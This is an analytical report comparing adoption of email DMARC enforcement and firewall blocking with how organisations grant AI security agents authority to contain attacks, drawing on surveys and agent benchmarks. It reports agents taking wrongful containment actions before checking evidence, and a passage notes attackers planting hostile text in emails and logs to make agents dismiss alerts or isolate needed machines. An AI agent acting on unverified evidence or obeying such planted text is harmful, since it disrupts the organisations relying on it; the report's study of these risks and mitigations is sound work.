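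Three email security companies counted again at the deadline. Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) reports that Agari found 851 of 1,144 domains, or 74%, at `p=reject`. Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* (2018) puts the figure at 62% of 1,311 domains, and Valimail (2018) found that 57% complied. The companies used different lists of domains, which probably explains most of the gap between Agari's and Proofpoint's counts, since Agari's 851 domains would be 65% of Proofpoint's list.

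The order did not cover the defence and intelligence agencies, which makes them a useful comparison group. Axios' *Many government agencies miss email security deadline* (2018) reports that they almost entirely did not comply. Agari's figures for each agency, added up, show how large the difference was:

| Domains in October 2018 | Total | No record | `p=none` | `p=quarantine` | `p=reject` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
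| Defence and intelligence | 65 | 61 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All others | 1,079 | 106 | 107 | 15 | 851 |

Of the other domains, 79% had reached `p=reject`, compared with none of the 65. Under 10% of all federal domains had been at `p=reject` a year earlier, so the two groups cannot have started very far apart. Intelligence agencies may have had their own reasons for publishing nothing, but those would hardly explain why so many of the other domains adopted `p=reject` within 12 months. The evidence for this route to blocking is stronger than for any other.

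The result is less impressive for domains that send email. A week before the deadline, Valimail found that 63% of compliant domains did not send email, SecurityWeek reports. Rejecting forgeries from such a domain cannot block legitimate mail, so agencies could comply there at no risk. Of the 278 domains in Agari's count that had no record or were at `p=none`, only 28 sent no email. If Valimail's 63% also applied to Agari's 851 compliant domains, a little over half of the domains that send email had reached `p=reject`, which is still several times the share before the order.

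Proofpoint says that between January and October 2018, the share of agencies using an outside DMARC provider rose from 7% to 21%, and the share working on DMARC in-house rose from 39% to 56%. The order seems to have led agencies to do the tuning as well as change the setting.

Most of them have not gone back. dmarcian's *Understanding CISA BOD 25-01 DMARC Requirements for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace*, about a later directive that again requires `p=reject`, includes a survey of 713 US government email domains, with 62% at `p=reject` and only 5% at `p=none`. In Valimail's *2026 State of DMARC Report*, which also covers state and local government, about half of domains enforced and under 6% were at `p=none`.

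### Ordering senders only to publish a policy

Google and Yahoo required much less of businesses in 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to have a DMARC record, but allow it to be set to `p=none`. Gmail has been stepping up enforcement since November 2025, including by rejecting mail that breaks its rules, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, but a sender at `p=none` can still comply.

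EasyDMARC (2026), which sells DMARC tools, found DMARC records on 29.1% of the top 1.8 million domains in 2023 and on 52.1% in early 2026. DMARC Report, citing the same research, says 233,249 domains enforced DMARC in 2023 and 411,935 in 2026. If EasyDMARC's sample was the same size in both years, about 45% of the domains with a record enforced it in 2023 and 44% in 2026.

*Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) argues that the 2024 rules failed to move domain owners to enforcement. In its July 2026 measurement of the top million domains, 46.9% of those with a DMARC record fully enforced it, slightly less than a month earlier. EasyDMARC describes 2026 as a shift "from compliance to enforcement", but its own figures hardly support this.

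Berezin is closer to the truth, but he overstates his case. About 179,000 more domains enforced in 2026 than in 2023, and the rules may have helped by getting their owners to start. But there is no exempt group for comparison, so it is unclear how many would have enforced without the rules.

Large organisations are more likely to enforce. Palisade (2026) found in August that 83.4% of the top 1,000 domains with a record enforced it, compared with 57.4% of those ranked between 90,000 and 100,000. Large organisations probably have more staff to do the work and lose more when criminals imitate them.

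### How far the comparison with email goes

DMARC is a useful comparison because domain owners face much the same choice as firewall operators, with the same fear of blocking legitimate traffic, and outsiders can count how many choose to block. Google's rule, unlike the US directive, allows monitoring without blocking. The card industry's PCI DSS is closer to Google's rule, since it accepts alerts if somebody investigates them immediately. The evidence from email suggests that many businesses will do only the minimum such a standard allows.

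An auditor cannot look up a firewall's mode in a public record. The auditor could send each website a harmless imitation of an attack and see whether the firewall blocks it, but this would test only a few rules.

Wrongful blocks are also harder to prevent on a firewall than in email, because a firewall has to classify text that customers can write in any way they like. Email checks mostly give a definite result once the sender has listed its legitimate services, although CISA warns that older mailing-list software and automatic forwarding can make genuine messages fail.

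And with DMARC, the domain owner only makes a request. In May 2026 the IETF, which sets internet standards, published a new version of DMARC, Herr and Levine's *RFC 9989* (2026). EmailLabs explains that a receiving server with no other information must now treat a message that fails under `p=reject` as if the policy were `p=quarantine`. A genuine message may therefore end up in a junk folder, where the recipient can still find it, whereas a customer's order that a firewall refuses can't be recovered this way.

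The new standard also removes an option that let owners enforce a policy gradually by applying it to a percentage of failing messages. CISA had pointed agencies to a 13-step Google schedule that went from monitoring failing messages to quarantining 1% of them and eventually rejecting all of them. According to Validity's *Setting the Standard*, the percentage was widely misunderstood and software applied it inconsistently. Owners can now request a test mode, in which receivers apply the next milder policy.

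Finally, forged email mainly harms the people who receive it, so a domain's owner has too little reason to prevent it. A firewall's operator usually suffers more of the harm from a breach and so already has more reason to prevent one. An order to block would therefore be less necessary, and it would do more harm where the operator had good reasons not to block.

### Costs and defaults

Testing by vendors and gradual rollouts make blocking less risky because they prevent wrongful blocks. Cloudflare's separation of detection from action may also make it less risky by giving operators better information. A known exploit makes not blocking riskier, as did the 2017 directive for agencies that would have had to report missing a deadline. Google's rule discouraged only having no record.

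Changing the default affects operators who do nothing, but it alters none of these costs for the organisation. During the Log4Shell attacks, Google Cloud told its customers to create a rule in their own policies, and Fastly's *Log4Shell attacks (CVE-2021-44228) insights* told customers they could enable rules. Customers of either company who did nothing did not get the new protection, while those with Cloudflare's managed rules already switched on did. None of the three companies gives the share of customers whose firewalls blocked the attack, which would have been a good test of defaults.

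After Log4Shell, Cloudflare also began giving new websites a small set of free rules. TechRadar reports that the rules are on by default, that Cloudflare designed them to cause few false positives, and that customers can turn them off. When React2Shell appeared, free customers got the new rule automatically, but Cloudflare had to remind paying customers to check that their managed rules were on.

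Berezin's data suggest how often people keep the setting they start with. More than 90,000 domains, about a fifth of those with a DMARC record, publish only the starter policy, `p=none` with no address for reports. Their owners are in monitor mode but have not asked for the results.

A default can also change who takes the blame. If a rule arrives set to block, an engineer who leaves it alone can blame the vendor for an outage, and the change records will show who turned it off if an attack gets through. But the vendor is then deciding for thousands of customers, and a mistake can reach them all at once, as McAfee's did in 2010. Blocking by default is therefore best kept for rules as narrow as the one for React2Shell, leaving operators to decide on broader rules based on their own traffic.

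## What does this record predict for AI agents that can contain attacks?

Security companies now sell AI agents that can investigate alerts and respond to them. In agentic containment, the agent isolates a machine, disables an account or cuts a connection to stop a suspected intrusion. In approval mode, it proposes the action and a person must confirm it. Operators therefore face much the same choice as they do between monitoring and blocking, except that one decision affects a whole computer or account instead of one request.

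### One attack, from alert to release

An attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, shows the stages. Microsoft's Defender software stopped the attack. Microsoft doesn't describe the system as a language-model agent, but an agent would go through the same stages.

An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch and run the attacker's code. At 09:23:20, two of Defender's detection engines raised alerts. The system combined the alerts and checked how far the attack had gone. It found malicious code running on one computer and no sign that the attack had spread to others, and at 09:25:02 it selected that computer for isolation. By 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the first detection, the computer could communicate only with Defender.

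A language-model agent can investigate each alert differently. IBM's agent ATOM draws up a task list for each alert, according to IBM's *How agentic AI enables an autonomous SOC with minimal human involvement*. If it lacks information about the machine, it queries other agents connected to the company's inventories and security software. It might find, for example, that the machine runs the payroll.

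Defender isolated QNET's computer without waiting for approval. In approval mode, the computer would have stayed connected after 09:25:02 until somebody approved the isolation. The security company Darktrace describes a similar case, in which its software recommended blocking a device that was downloading malware. The customer had chosen "Human Confirmation Mode", so the customer's security team had to apply the block by hand.

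Defender's isolation ends when a time limit expires or when staff release the machine. Microsoft lets staff undo containment actions from a list of everything the system has done. Undoing an action reconnects the machine, but it doesn't recover the work its owner lost in the meantime.

### Five predictions

Organisations will probably install agents much faster than they give them authority to act. In the 2013 SANS survey, 80% of respondents used some automatic blocking, but only 11% used it on all their traffic. An agent without this authority is more useful than a firewall without it, because the agent's investigation saves an analyst time even if a person makes the decision. This prediction would be wrong if most organisations that had run an agent for a year let it isolate ordinary office computers without approval. A survey in which most respondents used "some automation" would not refute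 it, since they might only let the agent close duplicate alerts.

A second prediction is that agents will first get authority over actions that are easy to reverse, affect few people and rest on strong evidence. IPS operators who blocked only on their most trusted rules made a similar choice. Microsoft's products have followed this order. According to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, Defender has automatically contained devices since October 2023, meaning that a company's other protected computers refuse to communicate with the suspect one. Automatic isolation, which cuts off the suspect computer itself, came later and covers only workstations. Microsoft says it acts only above a confidence threshold maintained at 99% precision.

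But a vendor chose that order, so it is weak evidence of what operators want. Darktrace lets customers choose between automatic action and human confirmation for each device or part of the network, and those settings would be better evidence. The prediction would fail if operators commonly let agents cut off servers before letting them isolate office computers.

Third, approval mode will outlast the trial that operators plan for it. Firewall manuals set a minimum period of observation but no maximum, and every new application or version of the rules gave operators a reason to start again. Agents add another reason, because vendors keep replacing the underlying model. israelcohen (2021), in the Microsoft blog post *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, reports that customers using an earlier generation of automation who stayed on the default of requiring approval "remained at high risk" because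 actions waited so long. Researchers could test the prediction by finding organisations that had set an end date for their trial. If most had switched to automatic action by that date, the prediction would be wrong.

Fourth, which operators give agents authority will depend more on defaults and blame than on measured accuracy. Microsoft made automatic action the default for new customers, and in February 2021 it also switched existing customers who had signed up for previews. israelcohen says organisations on full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed, but those that chose it may have differed in other ways. Microsoft had also improved its detection and let customers undo actions, so customers who then accepted automatic action may have been responding to either the default or the better product.

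This prediction would be wrong if, among customers of the same product, those whose agents made few mistakes in trials switched from monitoring to containment much more often than the rest, regardless of the default setting or who would be held responsible for an outage.

The last prediction, that one well-known harmful action will lead operators elsewhere to withdraw their agents' authority, is the least certain. Most organisations in ESG's 2021 survey had recently put a tool into monitor mode, but they were reacting to their own false positives. Nearly all of CrowdStrike's sensors were back online ten days after its outage, but that doesn't show which mode customers used. Turning off blocking would not have prevented the crash either.

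If an agent wrongly disabled thousands of accounts at a bank, the agent's other customers would have more reason to react, because they could avoid the same accident by choosing approval mode. The prediction would be wrong if such an incident became widely known and operators elsewhere had hardly changed their settings three months later.

### What an agent's investigation is worth

These predictions assume that operators will treat agents as they treated firewalls. One reason to expect faster adoption is that an agent can look for more evidence before acting, while a firewall rule usually has only the request. The extra evidence should raise P, the chance that an alarm is real.

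In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent made by their employer, AWS, on 794 simulated cloud incidents, 475 of them attacks and 319 false alarms. The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. They estimate that analysts working under time pressure recognise 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms, so the agent missed fewer attacks than people do but was no better at rejecting false alarms.

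The effect on P depends on what share of alerts are real. *CORTEX* (2025) cites industry reports that 40–45% of alerts are false and research that puts the figure near 99%, so the real share might be anywhere from 1% to about 55%.

The table below applies the AWS agent's accuracy to this range. It uses the costs assumed earlier for Capita, which were £500 for wrongly isolating an office computer and an average of £14,000 for a real alert that nobody acts on. For wrongly isolating a server that many people depend on, it uses an assumed cost of £50,000. The percentages in the column headings are the break-even probabilities.

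| Real alerts before investigation | Real among those the agent confirms | Office computer, no human response (3%) | Office computer, staff stop 80% (15%) | Server, no human response (78%) | Server, staff stop 80% (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | Isolate | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| 10% | 29% | Isolate | Isolate | Alert | Alert |
| 55% | 82% | Isolate | Isolate | Isolate | Alert |

In each row, the investigation changes the decision in one case. For example, if 10% of alerts are real and staff stop 80% of attacks, isolating an office computer on every alert would cost more than it saved. Isolating it only after the agent has confirmed the alert would save money, because 29% of confirmed alerts would be real, which is above the threshold of 15%. The server should stay connected in most cases, although an attack on a server may also cost more than £14,000, which would lower the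 last two thresholds.

The AWS agent did worse on alerts about malicious files, rejecting only 47.8% of false alarms in this category, which is the closest to the QNET attack. If 10% of these alerts are real, the agent's investigation would raise P to only 17%, barely enough to justify isolating the office computer if staff respond well.

Some agents investigate much less reliably. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave five common agent designs 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack scenario and let them search the surrounding logs. Each design missed at least 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts. When their searches returned no records, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although they may only have searched in the wrong place.

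Having an agent review its own answer did more harm than good. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but changed 79 right ones. In Tsegai and colleagues' own design, the sixth, one agent proposed a decision, another challenged it and a third judged between them. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Its results imply that about 95% of the alerts it passed on were real attacks. That is high enough to justify many containment actions. But 220 of the 225 attack alerts concerned someone scanning a website for weaknesses, so the result is weak evidence about whether the design could tell when to isolate an employee's computer.

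Agents also make far fewer decisions than firewalls. The simulated organisation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* produced over 400,000 log events a day but only 76 alerts. The model took 16 containment actions a day, and 14 were correct, so P was about 88%. A security team could check all 16 the same day and reverse the two mistakes, but it could not do this for thousands of blocked web requests.

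Agents may also need less preparation. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that one language-model agent, without retraining, matched the strongest entry trained by reinforcement learning in CAGE-2, a simulated test of network defence. Faster attackers also strengthen the case for letting an agent act, as they do for letting an intrusion prevention system block.

### Wrong targets and new mistakes

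An agent has to find the attack and leave everything else alone. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models from late 2025 on 40 simulated attacks each. The models received logs, alerts and emails, and had tools to isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. All four identified the real threat when they acted, but they also took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of the attacks, depending on the model. About half or more of all actions came before the model had looked up trusted evidence about the target.

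The results are less alarming when counted by action. The models took about 0.43 wrong actions for every correct one, so roughly 70% of their actions were right. At the costs in the table, that accuracy would justify isolating office computers but not servers. Newer models may also show more restraint than these four.

A stricter threshold reduces wrongful actions but lets more attacks through. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) used examples with known answers to set the score at which a model should intervene against a phishing email. For one model, this cut the share of legitimate emails that triggered an intervention from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of phishing emails caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. If 2% of emails were phishing, P, the share of interventions that are against phishing emails, would rise from 32% to 69%. But the control over false positives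 depends on future emails resembling the examples, and attackers have a strong incentive to change theirs.

The harm from a mistake also varies widely around the average. Disabling a chief executive's account during a takeover could do far more harm than disabling a trainee's, even if the evidence against the two accounts looked the same. e2e-assure, which runs security operations for other companies, warns that an agent able to isolate machines and disable accounts can do real damage if it acts on bad evidence.

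An agent's mistakes may also be harder to correct permanently. Adding an exception stops a firewall rule from repeating a mistake, but an agent's next mistake may come from different reasoning. In one experiment in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the model gave the same verdicts on all 169 alerts when it processed them again. But the output of Gemini 4, one of the models in the study, could vary even on its least random setting, and real alerts rarely repeat exactly.

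Operators' own standards change too. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) used real alerts from a large company to write instructions for an agent that sorts them. For each of four kinds of alert, they revised the instructions until the agent caught every threat in a set of 100 past alerts. On 150 later alerts of each kind, the agent caught every threat for three kinds but only 80.7% of threats for the fourth. They graded the agent against the decisions of the company's analysts, so some of the misses may reflect changes in what the analysts considered worth escalating.

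An exception is more dependable if it names a specific machine and is enforced outside the model. If a separate program refuses any request to isolate the payroll server, the agent can't isolate that server, whatever its reasoning. But this protects only the machines that somebody has thought to list.

Agents also read emails, logs and other material that attackers can influence, and hostile text in it may mislead them. Both Barnes and *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* found that it sometimes does. An attacker might try to make the agent dismiss a real alert or isolate a machine the business needs, much as forged traffic could make an IPS cut off a supplier.

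e2e-assure doesn't claim to have a complete fix. It keeps instructions separate from data and checks the model's conclusions against the original events and fixed rules. The recommended system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* limits the model's authority instead. It sends the alerts with the highest risk scores straight to analysts, along with certain rare and severe signals. As a result, 102 of the 127 attacks it detected reached a person whatever the model concluded.

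Being able to undo an action helps most when the action was a mistake. If an isolated machine is infected, releasing it too early lets the attacker back in. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models disk copies and security alerts from ten compromised cloud machines and asked them to report what had happened and plan the repairs. The best model scored 72.4%, and no model found and planned repairs for every problem on even one machine. On average, the models scored 58.8% at detecting the mechanisms that attackers leave behind to keep their access. An agent may be good enough to isolate a computer long before it is good enough to declare it clean, so a person should keep control of the decision to release for longer than the decision to isolate.

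### The view that the argument is already over

Some people in the industry reject the comparison with firewalls in monitor mode. *Autonomic Security* (2026), a blog post addressed to heads of security, argues that the objection about false positives was settled 20 years ago. It says antivirus software has quarantined files without asking since 1987, and IPSs have dropped packets since the mid-2000s. It also says operators tolerated false positives from an IPS better than those from an IDS, because a wrongful block was disruptive but easy to fix, while a false alert wasted an analyst's time when an attack might still be running.

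According to the post, the remaining obstacles are managers who reward inaction and a lack of written rules on what the security team may do. It proposes making containment the default for everything not on a protected list. Owners of important applications would have until a deadline to ask for special treatment. If payroll then failed because nobody had registered an account it depended on, the security team would have acted within policy.

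Microsoft calls autonomous defence "now the standard". It says older automation relied on fixed procedures that were triggered by single alerts and tuned by hand, whereas its attack disruption connects evidence from across the organisation before acting. If that is right, operators' caution about unreliable rules is a poor guide to how they will treat the new systems.

Operators do accept some automatic action, particularly where the possible damage is limited, as the blog post says. But the post gives no figures for its claim that the dispute is over, and the surveys contradict it. Although IPS functions became a normal part of firewalls, about half of the next-generation firewall users in the Ponemon Institute's 2013 survey said they had set application control only to monitor and report.

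The post also concedes that a wrongful block may take days to undo if the request to release the account goes through the ordinary IT helpdesk. It therefore says that a containment action isn't ready for automation unless the team can explain it and reverse it within 60 seconds. It agrees with the predictions made here about blame and about starting with narrow, reversible actions.

Default settings are a better reason to doubt that operators will install these agents before they let them act. Microsoft says Defender for Endpoint customers only have to connect their devices to get automatic disruption. Defender for Business also removes threats automatically by default, according to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*. Customers who keep these defaults let the software act from the day they install it.

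If defaults matter as much as the fourth prediction implies, the first prediction should hold only for agents that start in approval mode or make the customer choose. Vendors will probably be slowest to make automatic action the default for servers and senior accounts, where a single mistake could lead a customer to leave.

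## Do the figures of 2025 and 2026 fit the prediction?

In 2013 SANS found that 80% of IPS operators used some automatic blocking and 11% used it on all their traffic. *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) reports almost the same split among security teams. Asked "Have you integrated automated response mechanisms in your operations?", 13% said fully, 66% said partially and 15% said not at all.

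The two surveys covered different things, so the match may be partly luck. A team could answer "partially" because a script quarantines one kind of email, and an answer of "fully" leaves unclear whether a person has to confirm each action. The 2025 question also applied to every kind of automation. Of the respondents' organisations, 76% automated their response with predefined playbooks and 36% with machine learning.

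Rapid7, a security company, sponsored the survey. Lemon gives no total for the sample, but 51 respondents from banking and finance made up 17% of it, so about 300 people took part. The share with full automation had been 16% in 2024. Lemon thinks it fell because of caution about false positives and disruption to the business, but in samples of this size a change of three points could easily be due to chance. The next edition, *SANS 2026 Detection and Response Survey Report* (Lemon, 2026), was due on 9 December 2026.

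### Agents installed and agents allowed to act

The first prediction was that organisations would install agents much faster than they gave them authority to act. Many surveys count only who uses AI, which is weak evidence of how much authority it has. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that 79% of 444 security operations staff used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. An analyst who pastes a log into a chatbot would count towards the 79%.

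Three surveys, all by companies that sell AI security products, asked what the AI may do. The research firm AimPoint Group questioned 1,540 people in 14 countries in October and November 2025 for Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Darktrace says most of them held leadership roles. Asked about the "level of AI autonomy" in their security operations centre, 14% said AI could act independently, including taking some remediation actions, 70% said it could act with human approval, and 13% said it only recommended actions.

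*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners conducted for Prophet Security. Only the 40% who already used AI, about 100 people, described what it was allowed to do. Of these, 44% said the AI recommended actions that a person then carried out, 13% limited it to read-only work, and 43% let it carry out at least low-risk actions automatically.

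The third survey, by the security start-up Strike48, covered 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*, 30% gave agents high or full autonomy, 23% let them act within defined boundaries, and 47% had people carry out the actions or approve them beforehand.

| Survey | Who answered | A person decides on every action | AI takes some actions alone |
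|---|---|---|---|
| Darktrace, late 2025 | 1,540 security staff | 83% | 14% |
| Kohgadai, August 2026 | About 100 people whose teams run AI | 57% | 43% |
| Strike48, later in 2026, in Infosecurity Magazine | Some or all of 534 leaders | 47% | 53% |

If 43% of the teams running AI in Prophet Security's survey let it act, that is about 17% of the whole sample, which is close to Darktrace's 14%. Strike48's figure is higher even as a share of its whole sample. In that survey, 74% of respondents had deployed agents, so if only they answered the question about autonomy, about 39% of all respondents let agents act.

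Darktrace's results support the prediction most directly, because the same people answered questions about whether they had installed AI and how much authority they gave it. Of its respondents, 67% said they used agentic AI, and 14% said they let AI act alone. Even if everyone in the 14% used agentic AI, only about a fifth of agentic AI users let AI act alone.

But the 67% is probably too high. Darktrace itself suspects that some respondents confused one type of AI with another. *The Agentic SOC* (DeMattia and Gruber, 2026) reports that 31% of respondents in a Google-commissioned survey of 300 practitioners were using agentic AI in production. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports 25% from a survey by the threat intelligence company Flashpoint. If 31% is right, Darktrace's 14% could be nearly half of all organisations with agents, and the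 gap between installing agents and letting them act would be much smaller than predicted.

Strike48's survey is the best evidence against the prediction, since a majority let agents act. Strike48's earlier survey of 100 leaders, *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), found that 84% said agents should do the first level of security work but only 22% were ready to automate it. eSecurity Planet's *Agentic Security* adds that 36% had deployed agents for at least one use in production. If the share with agents rose from 36% in May to 74% later in the year, about half of the organisations with agents had used them for only a few months, and many had given them authority to act almost at once. But the two samples differed, and a rise that fast would be surprising.

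Organisations also seem to be delegating quickly to AI outside security operations. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Those actions could be anything from answering a customer to changing a server, so the figure is weak evidence about containment.

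None of these surveys asked whether an agent could isolate an office computer without approval, or gave separate results for organisations that had run an agent for a year. An agent working within "defined boundaries" might only close duplicate alerts. The figures for late 2025 support the first prediction, and those for 2026, when the gap may have been closing, support it less clearly.

### Which actions come first

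The prediction was that operators would first automate actions that are easy to reverse, affect few people and rest on strong evidence. Kohgadai's figures fit this. Of the teams running AI, 30% let it carry out only low-risk actions automatically, and 13% extended this to medium-risk ones. None gave it full unsupervised autonomy. But each team presumably decided for itself what counted as low risk, and the reported answers include no category for a team that automated a risky action before a safe one.

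Palmer writes that teams using or piloting agents have them retrieve information and rank alerts, and also block internet addresses and update blacklists. Blocking an address is easy to undo, but it affects everyone who shares the address. Operators may therefore care more about how easily they can reverse an action than about how many people it could affect.

Advice to operators follows the same order. In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac of the technology company Dariel recommends letting an agent isolate a single laptop with little or no approval. He would give it less authority over actions that are harder to reverse or affect more of the organisation, and forbid some actions entirely. Zeltser's *The Security Autonomy Matrix* separates the steps within one task. An agent that removes phishing emails can safely read every mailbox, but one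 wrong deletion may permanently destroy a legitimate message. Zeltser therefore sets the agent's autonomy for each kind of action, much as an IPS operator sets a mode for each rule.

Slankamenac suggests that managers accept perhaps one or two wrong actions in a hundred. This is far more cautious than the costs assumed for Capita would require, since at those costs isolating an office computer is worthwhile even if only 3% to 15% of the alerts are real. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an agent that is right 98% of the time on average may still act on some doubtful alerts. But a team that insisted on 98% would probably leave many computers connected when isolating them would have been better.

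The idea that operators will insist on strong evidence first has less support. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a survey, sponsored by the security company Backslash, of 536 IT and security professionals whose organisations used AI or planned to. Asked in which areas they were confident in AI's decisions "without human interaction", 37% chose incident response and only 30% chose confirming that a threat was real.

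So more people trusted AI to respond to an attack than to establish that there was one. Some may have been thinking of harmless parts of the response, such as collecting logs. Despite this confidence, only 7% of respondents using AI described their deployment as fully autonomous, with very little oversight.

The figures from 2025 and 2026 support what the second prediction says about risk and reversibility. However, none of the surveys compared servers with office computers, and that comparison could have refuted the prediction.

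### Does approval mode end?

The third prediction, that operators would keep approval mode for longer than the trial they had planned, is untested. None of the surveys included a question about whether an organisation had set an end date, and none followed the same organisations from approval to automatic action. They therefore can't show how long the change took, which actions operators automated first, or whether they later returned to approval.

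Some answers suggest that approval mode could last. In Darktrace's survey, 74% of respondents said they were limiting AI's autonomy until its decisions became easier to explain, but 89% said they already had good visibility into the reasoning behind its outputs. At least 63% must have given both answers. Either they needed more than good visibility before lifting the limit, or they kept it after their condition for lifting it had been met.

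The most common requirement among Strike48's respondents for trusting agents to act was proven accuracy in their own environment over time, which 57% listed. This is sensible, but an operator who never decides how much accuracy or time is enough can stay in approval mode indefinitely. The firewall manuals didn't set these thresholds either. Operators can also require approval for work that involves no containment. In Kohgadai's survey, 57% of the teams running AI still required a person to review every verdict before closing the alert.

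Security teams' plans are a poor guide to what they will do. Crowley reports that in three successive surveys, more respondents planned to move their operations centre to the cloud within a year than had done so in the year before. If plans to give agents authority are similarly unreliable, surveys of intentions will make approval mode look more temporary than it is.

The 70% who had dropped some human approvals within a year are evidence in the other direction, though mostly from outside security operations. In the same article, Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, describes organisations that give agents broad permissions and plan to restrict the agents once they understand them better, "but that day rarely comes". If he is right, the first setting tends to persist, whether strict or loose, and approval mode would last only where operators started with it.

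Zeltser's framework is meant to prevent this drift. Each entry in its table of agent permissions has an expiry date, a responsible person and a list of events that reopen the decision. The table includes tasks where a person still approves every action, so an operator who followed the framework would have to decide regularly whether approval was still worth the delay. But the framework is advice and contains no data on how many operators do this.

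### How much time attackers leave

That delay matters more if attackers are getting faster, because faster attacks lower r, the chance that staff stop an attack in time. CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the time from an intruder's first access to the first move to another machine. Kohgadai quotes CrowdStrike's 2026 figures for criminal intrusions, which give an average of 29 minutes and a fastest time of 27 seconds.

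Analysts usually take longer than 29 minutes, the average breakout time, to pick up and investigate an alert. In Prophet Security's survey, the median wait before an analyst picked up an alert was 23 minutes, and the median investigation took about 45. The averages were 55 and 75 minutes. An agent could shorten the investigation, but in approval mode a person still has to see its request. If that request waited 23 minutes, the agent would have only six minutes for everything else before an average breakout, even if the first alert came at the moment of entry.

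Automatic action would be quick enough to contain the average intruder but not always the fastest. Microsoft's software took 128 seconds to isolate the infected computer at QNET, which would be too late for an intruder who moved on in 27 seconds.

Loss can come well after breakout, however. Capita's attacker, for example, began copying data only a week after getting in. Staff who miss the breakout can still prevent most of the damage if they find every machine the intruder has reached. They may also look at an urgent alert much sooner than the median one. So a breakout time of 29 minutes does not reduce r to zero.

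Uninvestigated alerts reduce it more certainly. Organisations in Prophet Security's survey left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said that at least one alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* gives a figure of 55% from a Dropzone AI survey. Both companies sell AI that investigates alerts, so they benefit from high figures.

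If ignored alerts are as likely to be real as the others, r can be at most 0.72 with the first figure and 0.45 with the second. At the costs assumed for Capita, the break-even probability for isolating an office computer would fall from 15% at r = 0.8 to about 11% at r = 0.72 or 6% at r = 0.45. It would fall less if staff are good at choosing which alerts to ignore.

Surveys also suggest that many organisations can't rely on people to respond quickly. In Lemon's survey, 40% typically responded to confirmed threats within minutes and 38% within hours. Only 3% responded within seconds, down from 8% a year earlier. SANS (2026) found that 68% of organisations detected attacks on accounts and identities within 24 hours, but only 55% contained them in that time.

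It is less clear how much of the attackers' speed comes from AI. In Bromiley's survey, 45% of respondents had confirmed an AI-enabled attack in the past year and another 33% suspected one. But among Kohgadai's respondents who had seen AI-driven attacks, 64% named phishing or similar deception that showed signs of AI-written text as the most common form. Better phishing emails don't make an intruder move faster after getting in, but they may still reduce r by producing more alerts, so that each alert waits longer for an analyst.

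Faster attacks don't show that operators have accepted automatic action. Slankamenac argues that early detection achieves little if the response has to wait for approval. If his view were common, teams with agents should have been responding faster, but SANS's respondents reported slower responses. Lemon suggests that incidents have become more complex, so teams take longer to check them before acting.

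### Defaults, blame and accuracy

The fourth prediction was that defaults and blame would matter more than measured accuracy in determining which operators gave agents authority. Testing this requires comparing customers of the same product whose agents differ in accuracy, and none of the surveys did so. The prediction is untested, though what operators say they want is evidence against it.

Practitioners put accuracy first when asked what would make them trust agents. Accuracy was also the most common requirement in Strike48's survey, and 87% of DeMattia and Gruber's respondents called proven reliability and hands-on validation critical or important. Kohgadai writes that the teams reporting the largest gains from AI measure how often it agrees with their own analysts and give it more autonomy as agreement rises, but gives no figures for this relationship.

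However, more of Bromiley's respondents measured the time and money that AI saved (45%) than tracked any one of three measures of its accuracy. Of the respondents, 37% tracked precision, the share of AI detections that are real, which is the closest measure to P. Only 25% tracked the share of real threats that the AI caught, and 17% formally tracked its false positive rate. Operators who track only savings can't use accuracy to decide how much authority to give an agent.

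Some teams also let AI act without requiring high measured accuracy. In Kohgadai's survey, 30% of those running AI said its verdicts matched an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time, but 43% let it take some actions automatically. At least 13% therefore let it act when agreement was lower or had not been measured. This may be reasonable for low-risk actions.

Products differ in how much authority they start with. Brett Candon of Dropzone AI told ITPro that his company's agent runs in a read-only mode, without privileges to change the customer's environment. Microsoft made automatic action the default in Defender. If a survey found that Microsoft's customers let AI act more often than Dropzone's, the default would be one obvious explanation. Another is that customers who wanted automatic action might have chosen Microsoft for that reason.

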